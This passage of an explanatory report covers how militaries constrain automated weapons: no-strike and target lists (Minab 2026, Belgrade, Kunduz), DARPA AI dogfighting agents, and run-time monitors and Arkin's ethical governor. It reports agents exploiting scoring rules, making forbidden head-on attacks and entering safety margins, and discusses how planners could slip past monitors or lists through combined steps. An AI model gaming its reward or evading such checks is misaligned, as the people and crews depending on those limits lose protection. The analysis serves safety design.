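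The British changes were narrower. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every crew test its aircraft's IFF with a controller after takeoff, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. With either measure, the crew of ZG710 could have learned that they had lost their exemption in time to use the procedures for that situation.

The Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. It added checks on decisions to fire, put cases like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the software's classifications. Hawley thought these changes were not enough. Courses were not much longer, crews still moved to other jobs before they became expert, and similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

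More human control helps only if operators have the time and knowledge to disagree with the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis, a similar system on US Navy ships. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, whereas the Navy trained its sailors to make decisions themselves. Nevertheless, in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, under great stress, reported a military aircraft descending.

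A Navy training manual from 1991 also shows how time pressure can reverse a default. It warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew had to assume the contact was an enemy. A ship that starts from weapons tight would then act much as it would under weapons free, just when a mistake is most likely.

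The problem has continued since the Patriot reforms. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was accompanying and narrowly missed another. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reports that investigators found the accident entirely avoidable and cited rushed training and failed equipment.

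## The 2026 Minab school strike and the limits of no-strike lists

Unlike a friendly aircraft, a school or hospital can't identify itself by answering a radio signal, so its protection depends on somebody recording what it is, keeping the record correct and getting it to the people who are about to fire. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary US military inquiry attributed the strike to American forces.

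The strike didn't involve an autonomous weapon. Munitions experts identified the missile remains as Tomahawks, according to Airwars (2026), an organization that records civilian harm in war. The missiles flew to coordinates that officers had chosen, so they didn't need a target profile. But the mistake was in the military's lists, and commanders would probably rely on the same lists when deciding where to let an autonomous weapon operate.

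### How the lists fit together

A 2012 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, sets the rules for the no-strike list. The regional command, which for Iran is US Central Command (CENTCOM), compiles the list and must keep it current. Typical entries are hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies and refugee camps. A protected place can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, but someone with the authority to remove it from the list must do so first.

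The doctrine manual *Joint Targeting* (2013) describes the lists of targets that forces may attack. A restricted target list contains lawful targets that forces may attack only within set limits. For example, a commander might allow forces to jam a radio station but not destroy it. The commander approves a prioritized selection from the other targets that staff have prepared. This selection works as an allow-list for attacks planned in advance. Forces can also attack targets that turn up during the fighting. The no-strike list matters more for these targets because nobody has studied them beforehand.

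Staff both vet and validate a proposed target. Vetting tests whether the intelligence is accurate, such as whether a building really is a barracks. Validation tests whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. If the target has been wrongly described, an officer can carry out validation correctly and still approve an attack on a school.

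*The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes vetting as optional. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the attack on Iran, but it is unclear whether it also vetted them. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

The no-strike list is a weaker second check on the target list than it looks, because both depend on the same information. If a database describes a school as a naval facility, staff may well put it on the target list and have no reason to put it on the no-strike list, so comparing the two lists reveals no conflict.

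### The building in Minab

The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall appeared between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. An Associated Press assessment, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published in July, places the school inside the same walled compound as a Guard base but fenced off from it.

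The building was easy to identify as a school. According to Airwars, a Reuters investigation found that the school had been online for years, with dozens of photographs of its pupils, and appeared in a local business listing. Satellite images from the months before the strike showed playground markings.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars puts the toll at 157 to 168 and has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced a final toll of 156, down from an earlier 168. Iranian authorities had also reported at least 175 dead, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). A UN fact-finding mission said in early March that most of the victims appeared to be schoolgirls (TimesLIVE, 2026), but the prosecutor later counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead students. The mission went on to investigate the strike, according to Middle East Eye's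 *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school*.

### How a school stayed on the target list

In a July letter to the US defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) said that the school had been on the lists of verified targets and that staff kept revalidating it as a military target after an analyst raised concerns in 2019. Officials have not agreed in public on what they thought the building was. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March, one person familiar with the strike said that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area but did not know whether somebody had confused it with the school.

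The Decoder reports that the analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward without updating MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years behind schedule.

The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least two years after the wall went up. Reuters found that the school's colored walls were visible from space by 2018. The old pictures therefore probably already showed a separate building that didn't look much like a naval facility, but the description attached to them was out of date. Newer pictures would have helped only if somebody had looked at them and questioned the description.

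In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports for CNN that the military also had a more general warning in its databases, which alerted users when intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said they did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were repeated and called for staff to verify the intelligence again.

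The analyst's note was specific but didn't reach the target database, while the warnings about age reached the people approving targets but may have been too general to persuade them. In the mid-2010s, some US target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. If the data on Iran were similarly old, the same warning would have appeared beside a great many targets, most of them still military, and commanders could easily have come to see it as a formality.

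Public accounts don't say whether the school was on a no-strike list. It probably wasn't, since the target database listed it as a military site. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites military experts who said the military would have removed the building from the target list if it had identified it as a school.

An entry on an approved list doesn't by itself make a strike lawful. Human Rights Watch says attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. Feasibility depends on how much time the staff had and what information they could get, but an online search for the school would have taken minutes.

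Most of this comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. The investigators submitted a report to CENTCOM in April, according to Cohen. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike" but did not accept responsibility. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. They were still unpublished on November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

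### What Maven contributed

Maven is a targeting system made by the software company Palantir. According to the Pentagon's description in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield during the war. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed munitions and directions of attack, much like the weapon-target pairing software that the Army has tested.

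Accounts differ on whether Maven also picked targets. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's language model Claude, which was part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The two accounts may differ partly in wording, since an officer short of time may treat a suggested point of interest as a target.

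The evidence on Minab points mainly to human error. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, thought the base was a "deliberate" target, one that people had selected in advance from a list compiled over decades. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). However, Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials also blamed over-reliance on AI.

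Both can be true. The wrong description predates Maven's use in the war by years, so Maven can't have created it. But if Maven took the description from the database, gave the target a priority and proposed a weapon, it would have made an old mistake look like part of a finished plan, and reviewers may be less likely to question the target's description when they see it in that form.

### Belgrade, 1999

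During NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to attack a Yugoslav arms procurement office about 300 meters away. George Tenet, the agency's director, explained the mistake to a congressional committee in July 1999.

A CIA officer had the street address of the office but not its coordinates, and estimated them from the numbering on nearby streets, a method far too imprecise for targeting a bomb. The coordinates the officer arrived at were those of the Chinese embassy. China had moved its embassy there in 1996, but the databases the military used to check targets still listed it at its old address, so the reviewers found nothing protected at the coordinates.

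The no-strike entry protected a building that the embassy had left three years earlier. Old entries are usually harmless to the place they name, since at worst the military spares a building it could have attacked. The danger is at the new address, which has no entry.

As at Minab, someone had doubts about the target. An intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the procurement office, though he or she did not know it was an embassy, and raised this informally with people working on targets, but the attack went ahead. The officer's doubt should have stopped the strike if the process required proof that a place was a military target, but would have had no effect if the process spared only places proven to be protected.

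### Kunduz, 2015

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). CENTCOM reported at least 30 deaths in its investigation, published in April 2016, while MSF counted 42. The no-strike list included the hospital at its correct location.

The crew didn't have the no-strike list. They had taken off early for what they thought was an emergency, without the usual briefing, and nobody had loaded it into the aircraft's systems. An electronic link failed in flight, so headquarters couldn't send updates. The crew were looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. They had moved farther away after a missile threat, and from there the coordinates led their sensors to an open field. They searched nearby for a large building that matched the description they had received, and found the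 hospital.

General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram about a minute before firing. The staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. MSF telephoned 12 minutes into the attack, but the aircraft had stopped firing by the time the headquarters understood the mistake.

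A computer can easily compare two sets of coordinates, a task poorly suited to a tired officer with a minute to spare. If the software at Bagram had automatically checked every reported target against the no-strike list, it would probably have caught this one.

### Which faults speed makes worse

| Strike | What the attackers believed they were hitting | No-strike entry | Check most likely to have prevented it |
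|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | A procurement office | At the embassy's old address | Confirming the position of the office |
| Kunduz, 2015 | A building held by the Taliban | Correct, but the crew didn't have it | Comparing the coordinates with the list |
| Minab, 2026 | Part of a military site | Probably none | Rechecking the old target description |

Faster software could help prevent a failure like the one at Kunduz, as long as the aircraft, the headquarters and the database are connected. A better connection would not have helped in Belgrade, because the crew would have received the embassy's old address. At Minab, a link between the analyst's tool and the target database might have prevented the strike if somebody had then acted on the note.

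Outdated target entries become more dangerous as attacks speed up. If 0.2% of the military sites on a list become civilian each year and nobody updates the list, about 20 of 1,000 entries will be wrong after ten years. A force that attacks 20 targets a day will hit a wrong one every two or three days on average, and after the first mistake it can stop and recheck the rest of the list. A force that attacks all 1,000 on the first day will hit all 20 wrong ones before it learns that the list is outdated.

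The United States hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of its attacks on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. The military finished the first two stages of the damage assessment at Minab within a week. By early July, it had not ordered the usual third stage, a fuller review of the intelligence. A US official told Cohen the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage, but Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had restricted what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers. Either way, commanders still attacking Iran could not easily use what the investigators had learned to correct other entries.

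The speed of a war doesn't excuse failing to check fixed targets, such as buildings at a naval base, before it starts. If each check takes an analyst two hours, 50 analysts can recheck 1,000 entries in 40 hours each, or about a week. But the military may have lacked the people to do this. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill these jobs.

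One remedy would be to let entries on the approved list expire. For example, the software could remove any target that nobody had confirmed in the past year until somebody confirmed it again. As with any allow-list, the default would be not to strike, and here it would apply when the information was old. Expiry is stronger than a warning because commanders can't click past it. The force would lose some real targets at the start of a war, when surprise makes them most valuable. The same rule would be disastrous for a no-strike list, since a hospital would lose its protection whenever an analyst fell behind. Old no-strike entries should stay until somebody shows that they are wrong.

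Missing entries are harder to fix, particularly when the target is moving. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men inside died and the third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm laborers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

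No-strike lists cover places, so they could not have protected that vehicle. Commanders will face more decisions of this kind when software detects more vehicles, and the no-strike list will not help with any of them. Shabibi argues there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm.

AI might also help to keep the lists current. Albergotti notes that software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and that reviewers would normally have requested this if they had noticed something odd about the site. If the software checked every target, nobody would have to become suspicious first. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could also compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to review. If it flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, analysts could manage to examine those 50 even in a hurry.

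A check of this kind would very likely have flagged the school in Minab. But an enemy who knew about the check could list a barracks as a clinic, and many schools in poor or rural areas don't appear on any public map. A discrepancy is therefore a good reason to delay a strike until someone has examined the target, but finding none is only weak evidence that the target is military.

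## AI fighter pilots: permitted maneuvers and forbidden ones

A no-strike list limits where weapons may land, but when software flies an aircraft, people also have to limit how it moves, such as how low it may go and how close it may come to another plane. DARPA has tested AI "agents", programs that fly an F-16 by themselves, against human pilots. The agents didn't have to follow the pilots' training rules in the first tests, which were simulated, but they did in later tests with real aircraft.

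### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, eight teams competed in the finals of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated, guns-only dogfights (close-range fights between two aircraft). A Johns Hopkins University laboratory ran the event, which its staff describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). The teams' AI agents fought the laboratory's own agents on the first day and each other on the second. The top four then met in a knockout. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then won all five duels against "Banger", an experienced F-16 pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset.

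The scoring favored close, accurate shooting from any direction. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) explains that the simulated aircraft fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the attacker's nose. The damage was greatest at 500 feet and fell steadily to zero at 3,000. An aircraft that flew below 1,000 feet lost the fight.

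Human pilots may not practice head-on gun attacks like these. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022) requires a pilot within 9,000 feet of the target to stop any gun attack that comes from within 45 degrees of the target's nose. The contest gun reached only 3,000 feet, so every head-on shot would have broken this rule. Pilots must also normally stay at least 500 feet apart. The U.S. Navy training guide *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01* prohibits all head-on gun attacks. The Air Force manual dates from after the contest, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reported at the time that Heron's agent had gained an advantage because it didn't have to follow similar limits on distance and gun angle.

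Heron's agent seems to have relied heavily on head-on attacks. DeMay and colleagues, who organized the contest, call its accurate forward gun attacks the key to its success against Lockheed, and say it beat Banger with quick kills at the merge, when two aircraft first meet. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, which placed sixth, gives the same explanation in GTRI (2020). Fighter pilots had told its researchers that the way to win was to get behind an opponent and stay there, but Heron won by facing its opponents and shooting. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the agent flew straight at other aircraft while firing and sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision. None of these sources gives the number of head-on kills.

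Heron's agent broke no contest rules. The training rules are a deny-list for human pilots, and nobody had given that list to the software or deducted points for violating it. Lockheed's agent also learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, so the cause was probably the scoring rather than something specific to Heron's design.

The result is weaker evidence about real combat. The agents knew their opponent's exact position and speed at every moment, which no radar or human eye can provide. Dan Javorsek, who managed the program for DARPA, warned afterward that the agent might have exploited "some weird digital artefact", according to Verdict. The training rules exist mainly to prevent accidents and do not bind pilots in real combat. But a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris, a danger the scoring rules left out.

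### From simulation to the X-62A

DARPA's next program, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), put agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to take commands from experimental software. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems on the first flights, in December 2022, but some differences from simulation. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports 21 test flights by September 2023. The team reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code.

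In September 2023 the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the testers started with defensive maneuvers, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from a collision, which is too little time for a safety pilot to judge the situation and take over.

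The team built rules into both the agents' training and the aircraft's software. The agents taught themselves to fight in billions of simulations, which rewarded them for acceptable behavior and corrected them for mistakes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the simulations at first had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure. The team added these before the live flights. The aircraft also carried "safety trips", software that kept it within set flight limits, helped it avoid the ground and other aircraft, and blocked some uses of weapons. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, these trips let engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours without raising new safety questions.

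The Debrief reports that James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, said there were no violations of the training rules during the campaign. According to DVIDS, a US military media service, the pilots on board never had to use the safety switch in the dogfights. The simulated agents of 2020 had treated a near-collision as an ordinary tactic, so this record is good evidence that AI can dogfight within human rules when designers include them. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the agents, because the campaign would also have recorded no violations if a safety trip had stopped an agent just before one.

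The Air Force hasn't disclosed who won, and Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, declined to give the results because they are classified. The public therefore can't compare them with the 5–0 result of 2020 to estimate how much the rules hurt the agents' combat performance.

A later X-62A project, Have Remy, trained agents to evade missiles. The testers mainly wanted to know whether their training method would carry over from simulation to real flight, and they agreed that it had, Aerospace America reports. Lockheed's engineers again debugged the agents and tested updates within hours, according to The Aviationist (2026).

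The Air Force now wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). Many would be Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In October 2026 the Air Force announced that an F-22 had directed one of them in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November several flew in formation and practiced attacking aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Their software came from Shield AI, which had bought Heron in 2021. Another of the uncrewed jets has fired a real air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

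A rule about head-on gun attacks hardly matters for an aircraft that fires missiles from many miles away, but limits on altitude and separation still do. Designers can enforce those limits in three main ways.

### A penalty is a price

The simplest method is to penalize forbidden maneuvers in the planner's score, as the weapon-target example does for civilian harm. The planner will still choose a forbidden maneuver whenever it adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts.

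In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Ben Bell, an engineer at Heron, said the agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and protecting itself. It would attack with a 51% chance of a kill as it headed into a merge. If a kill earns 1 point, being shot down loses w points, avoiding the fight scores 0, and every attack ends in either a kill or being shot down, the agent should attack when its chance of a kill is above w/(1 + w). That threshold is 50% when w = 1 and 75% when w = 3. Bell said Heron could make the agent give more weight to its own safety. The agent would then attack less often, but it would still fly straight at an opponent whenever its chance of a kill was above the new threshold.

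By Pope and colleagues' formulas, the part of Lockheed's agent that chose its tactics earned about 5 points for each step with its guns on a target 2,000 feet away. It lost about 4 points for each step flown below 1,200 feet, which left a 200-foot margin above the real floor of 1,000 feet. A step at 1,100 feet with the guns on target therefore earned about 1 point overall, so the agent could gain by entering the margin. When the team trained one of the tactics, called "conservative shooter", good aim earned only 3 points, and the same step would have lost a point. A small change in the reward for aim can thus determine whether the agent stays out of the margin.

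A very large penalty for breaking a rule can make an agent too cautious. If the penalty equals the reward for 1,000 victories, the planner will reject any maneuver with more than a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule, even one that is certain to win. In a dogfight, where little is certain, an agent might then avoid fighting altogether. DeMay and colleagues also warn that rewards based on expert advice often encourage unintended behavior.

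### Libraries of checked maneuvers

Another method restricts the planner to an allow-list of maneuvers. Engineers simulate each maneuver from many starting positions and speeds, then record the conditions in which it is safe. During the flight, the planner can choose only the maneuvers whose conditions hold at that moment.

The Air Force restricts human pilots in a somewhat similar way. Its training manual defines several categories of maneuvering. In the strictest, an aircraft keeps a constant heading, speed and altitude. In another, it may turn up to 90 degrees to either side of its course. The loosest has no special limits beyond those of the aircraft type, but pilots may use it only above 5,000 feet and in good weather. When pilots are unsure which category applies, they must use the more restrictive one.

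A small library of permitted maneuvers can make an aircraft much less agile. At 560 miles per hour, a level turn through 180 degrees takes about 16 seconds at 5 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and about 10 seconds at 8 g. An aircraft whose library stops at 5 g would take six seconds longer for each turn, which is enough to lose a dogfight. Adding the 8 g turn would remove this disadvantage, but somebody would then have to check that turn at every relevant altitude, speed and weight.

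The evidence from real programs is thin. Lockheed's agent chose ten times a second among three tactics: getting behind the opponent, shooting aggressively and shooting conservatively. It won at least as often against every opponent as its best single tactic did, and far more often against many of them. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to a library of fixed maneuvers, which would be far more restrictive. Each of Lockheed's tactics was a neural network that controlled the stick and throttle 50 times a second, so it could fly countless different paths. Pope and colleagues say that choosing only among high-level behaviors may make an agent less effective, but they did not measure how much less. Lockheed's defeat by Heron doesn't show this either, since the two agents probably differed in many other ways.

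### Run-time monitors and the barrier condition

A run-time monitor checks the planner's commands during the flight and changes them only when necessary. F-16s already have such a system. It steers the aircraft away from the ground or another plane if the pilot doesn't, and it has saved several lives.

The designers first define a safe region with a number h that is positive inside the region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a minimum altitude, h can simply be the aircraft's height above the floor. The monitor then requires that

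dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is how fast h is changing, and α is a positive constant that the designers choose. The condition lets the aircraft approach the edge, but more slowly as it gets closer. Several times a second, the monitor predicts how the planner's next command would change h. If the command satisfies the condition, the monitor lets it through. Otherwise, it substitutes the most similar command that satisfies the condition.

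Suppose the floor is at 1,000 feet, α is 0.1 per second, and the planner wants to descend at 300 feet per second.

| Altitude (feet) | h (feet) | Fastest descent allowed (feet per second) | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 400 | Nothing |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 300 | Nothing |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 200 | Slows the descent to 200 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Slows the descent to 100 |
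| 1,100 | 100 | 10 | Slows the descent to 10 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Levels off |
| 800 | −200 | None | Makes the aircraft climb at 20 or more |

An aircraft that always descends as fast as the condition allows will have h = h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, where h₀ is its initial height above the floor. From 5,000 feet, it would be at about 2,470 feet after 10 seconds and 1,200 feet after 30, and would never reach the 1,000-foot floor. If a gust pushes it below the floor, h becomes negative and the aircraft must climb to satisfy the condition.

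A larger α gives the planner more freedom but requires harder corrections. To stay on the limit, the aircraft has to slow its descent at α²h. With α = 0.1 and h = 4,000 feet, that is 40 feet per second squared, or a little over 1 g, which is easy for a fighter. With α = 0.3, it is about 11 g, which would overload an F-16. The condition is a guarantee only if the aircraft can always meet it, so designers have to choose α to suit the aircraft.

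The Air Force's low-altitude rule for human pilots works similarly. Below 5,000 feet, a pilot may dive at no more than 45 degrees, or one degree for every 100 feet of altitude if that is less. At 600 feet per second, this allows a descent rate of about 386 feet per second at 4,000 feet, 300 at 3,000 and 104 at 1,000. These limits are very close to those of the barrier condition with α = 0.1 and the ground as the floor. But unlike the barrier condition, which limits the descent rate, the rule limits only the dive angle, so a faster aircraft may descend faster.

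In September 2024, engineers used the X-62A to test a monitor based on barrier conditions. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the monitor passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. If the tests had been a random sample of flights, 14 passes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 19%. Deliberate attempts are more informative than random flights, but a human pilot flew these tests, not an AI, and a planner could make many thousands of attempts in simulation.

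*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) does include an AI, though only in simulation. A neural network trained to hold a steady altitude, heading and speed flew a model of the X-62A toward another aircraft, and the monitor steered it away. The monitor needed no information about how the network made its decisions. This is a big practical advantage because, as Valpiani said in 2024, neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems. A short, readable monitor should be much easier to certify.

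### What a safe region can cover

The safe region is an allow-list of positions and speeds, and it covers every maneuver that stays within it. The barrier condition doesn't refer to specific maneuvers, so an agent could invent a rolling dive that no pilot has ever flown, and the monitor would allow it as long as the aircraft didn't approach the floor too fast.

A single condition on altitude and descent rate avoids much of the nearest unblocked strategy problem, because every dangerous dive breaks it, including dives that nobody thought to forbid. The planner may still spend a lot of time near the edge of the permitted region, so the designers should put the edge where flying is still safe even with sensor errors.

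Altitude suits this method because instruments can measure it, and engineers know how an aircraft's controls affect it. Collision avoidance is harder, because the other aircraft can move too. The designers have to assume a limit on how sharply it can turn, and the guarantee fails if it exceeds that limit.

The method doesn't work for a rule such as "do not approach in a way that looks like an attack". No instrument measures how an approach looks to the people on the other side, and the same flight path can seem routine in peacetime and hostile in a crisis. For example, in 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was only descending toward its base.

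Designers could use a substitute that instruments can measure, such as staying 30 miles from foreign warships. This rule would prevent some dangerous approaches, but it would also forbid harmless ones and allow a threatening one at 31 miles. Designers could instead train a neural network to rate how hostile an approach looks and use its rating as h, but a planner could then find approaches that the network wrongly rates as harmless. The rating could also become wrong while the aircraft flew straight and level, for example if a ship's crew heard that war had broken out.

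### Combinations of permitted steps

Checking each step separately doesn't guarantee that the whole sequence is safe. Pope and colleagues trained each of Lockheed's three tactics to stay above the floor. They still gave the part that switched between tactics its own penalty for flying low, because it could otherwise learn combinations that took the aircraft too close to the ground.

The same problem can arise with a library of fixed maneuvers. Suppose a diving turn loses 1,500 feet, and engineers have approved it for altitudes of 3,000 feet and above. If the software checks only that the turn is on the list, the planner can fly the aircraft into the ground by doing the turn twice from 3,000 feet. Checking the starting altitude each time prevents this. But the aircraft could also finish a permitted turn at 1,500 feet with a 2,000-foot ridge just ahead and no safe maneuver in the library. Each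 maneuver must therefore end in a position from which at least one other can safely begin.

A monitor that applies the barrier condition continuously doesn't have this problem with altitude, because every moment of every maneuver has to satisfy the same condition. But two conditions can conflict. If another aircraft dives at a plane that is already near its minimum altitude, one condition may require the plane to climb and the other to descend. The plane may be able to turn away, but if it can't, it also can't stop in midair, so the designers need to have decided which condition takes priority.

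Combinations of permitted maneuvers are hardest to check when the harm comes from how they look together. Four drones might each fly a permitted patrol route, at a permitted height and distance from a foreign warship. If they all turn toward the ship at once from different sides, its crew could reasonably conclude that the ship is under attack. A monitor on each drone would detect no violation, so the four routes would have to be checked together.

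Software offers an analogy. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) concludes that lists of approved or forbidden tools give only imperfect safety for AI agents that can run programs. For example, if one approved tool can run any program, the list in effect permits everything a program can do. In the paper's basic proof, an agent runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm means predicting whether the first program will finish, and no method can do that for every program. The paper also shows that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

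These proofs don't apply directly to aircraft, whose altitude and speed have known physical limits. But a maneuver library could include an entry that is almost as general as a tool that runs any program, such as one that permits the aircraft to fly through any series of points the planner chooses. With enough points, the planner could trace almost any path the aircraft can fly, including the dives the designers left off the list.

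## Arkin's ethical governor: firing only with a permission and no prohibition

Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed a component that checks whether a robot may shoot, much as the run-time monitors on test fighters check whether a command is safe to fly. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it can block any command to use lethal force.

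### The rule

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) divide the governor's rules into obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", and prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. Let O₁ to Oₘ be the obligations and F₁ to Fₙ the prohibitions, each of them true if it applies to the proposed attack. The governor lets the robot fire only if

(O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₘ) and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ)

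The governor lets the robot fire only if at least one obligation applies and no prohibition does. The obligations work as an allow-list and the prohibitions as a deny-list. Without any obligations the robot would never fire, and without any prohibitions it could still fire only at what an obligation covers. An attack that nobody thought of matches neither list, so the governor blocks it, whereas a deny-list alone would let it through.

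When an obligation applies and the attack passes the other checks, the robot fires, whereas a permission would only give it the option. Designers who wanted to leave room for restraint could replace the obligations with permissions without changing the default for unlisted attacks.

The deny-list also catches some mistakes in the allow-list. The earlier allow-list of 200 options had two unacceptable ones on average. A deny-list that independently included nine in ten of the unacceptable options would cut that to 0.2, as much as a second check of every entry would. But one wrong fact can cause errors in both lists, as the old description of the school in Minab probably would have.

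### From a proposed attack to a shot

The governor works only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, the target is a military necessity and a person has accepted responsibility. The robot must also be sufficiently certain what the target is, by a threshold that people set before the mission. The steps are then:

1. The robot's controller proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns data from the sensors, the mission plan and outside intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
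3. It loads the active rules from two databases, one for the laws of war and one for the mission's rules of engagement.
4. It checks the prohibitions, and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
5. It checks the obligations, and blocks the attack if none of them applies.
6. It looks for a weapon and a release position that keep the harm acceptable, and blocks the attack if it finds none.

In the last step, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It considers every release position that would work, discards those that violate a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and damage to buildings for the rest. It keeps the least harmful position and compares its estimated harm with a ceiling that depends on the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, and levels 3 and 4 a medium amount. If the harm is above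 the ceiling, the governor tries the next most effective weapon.

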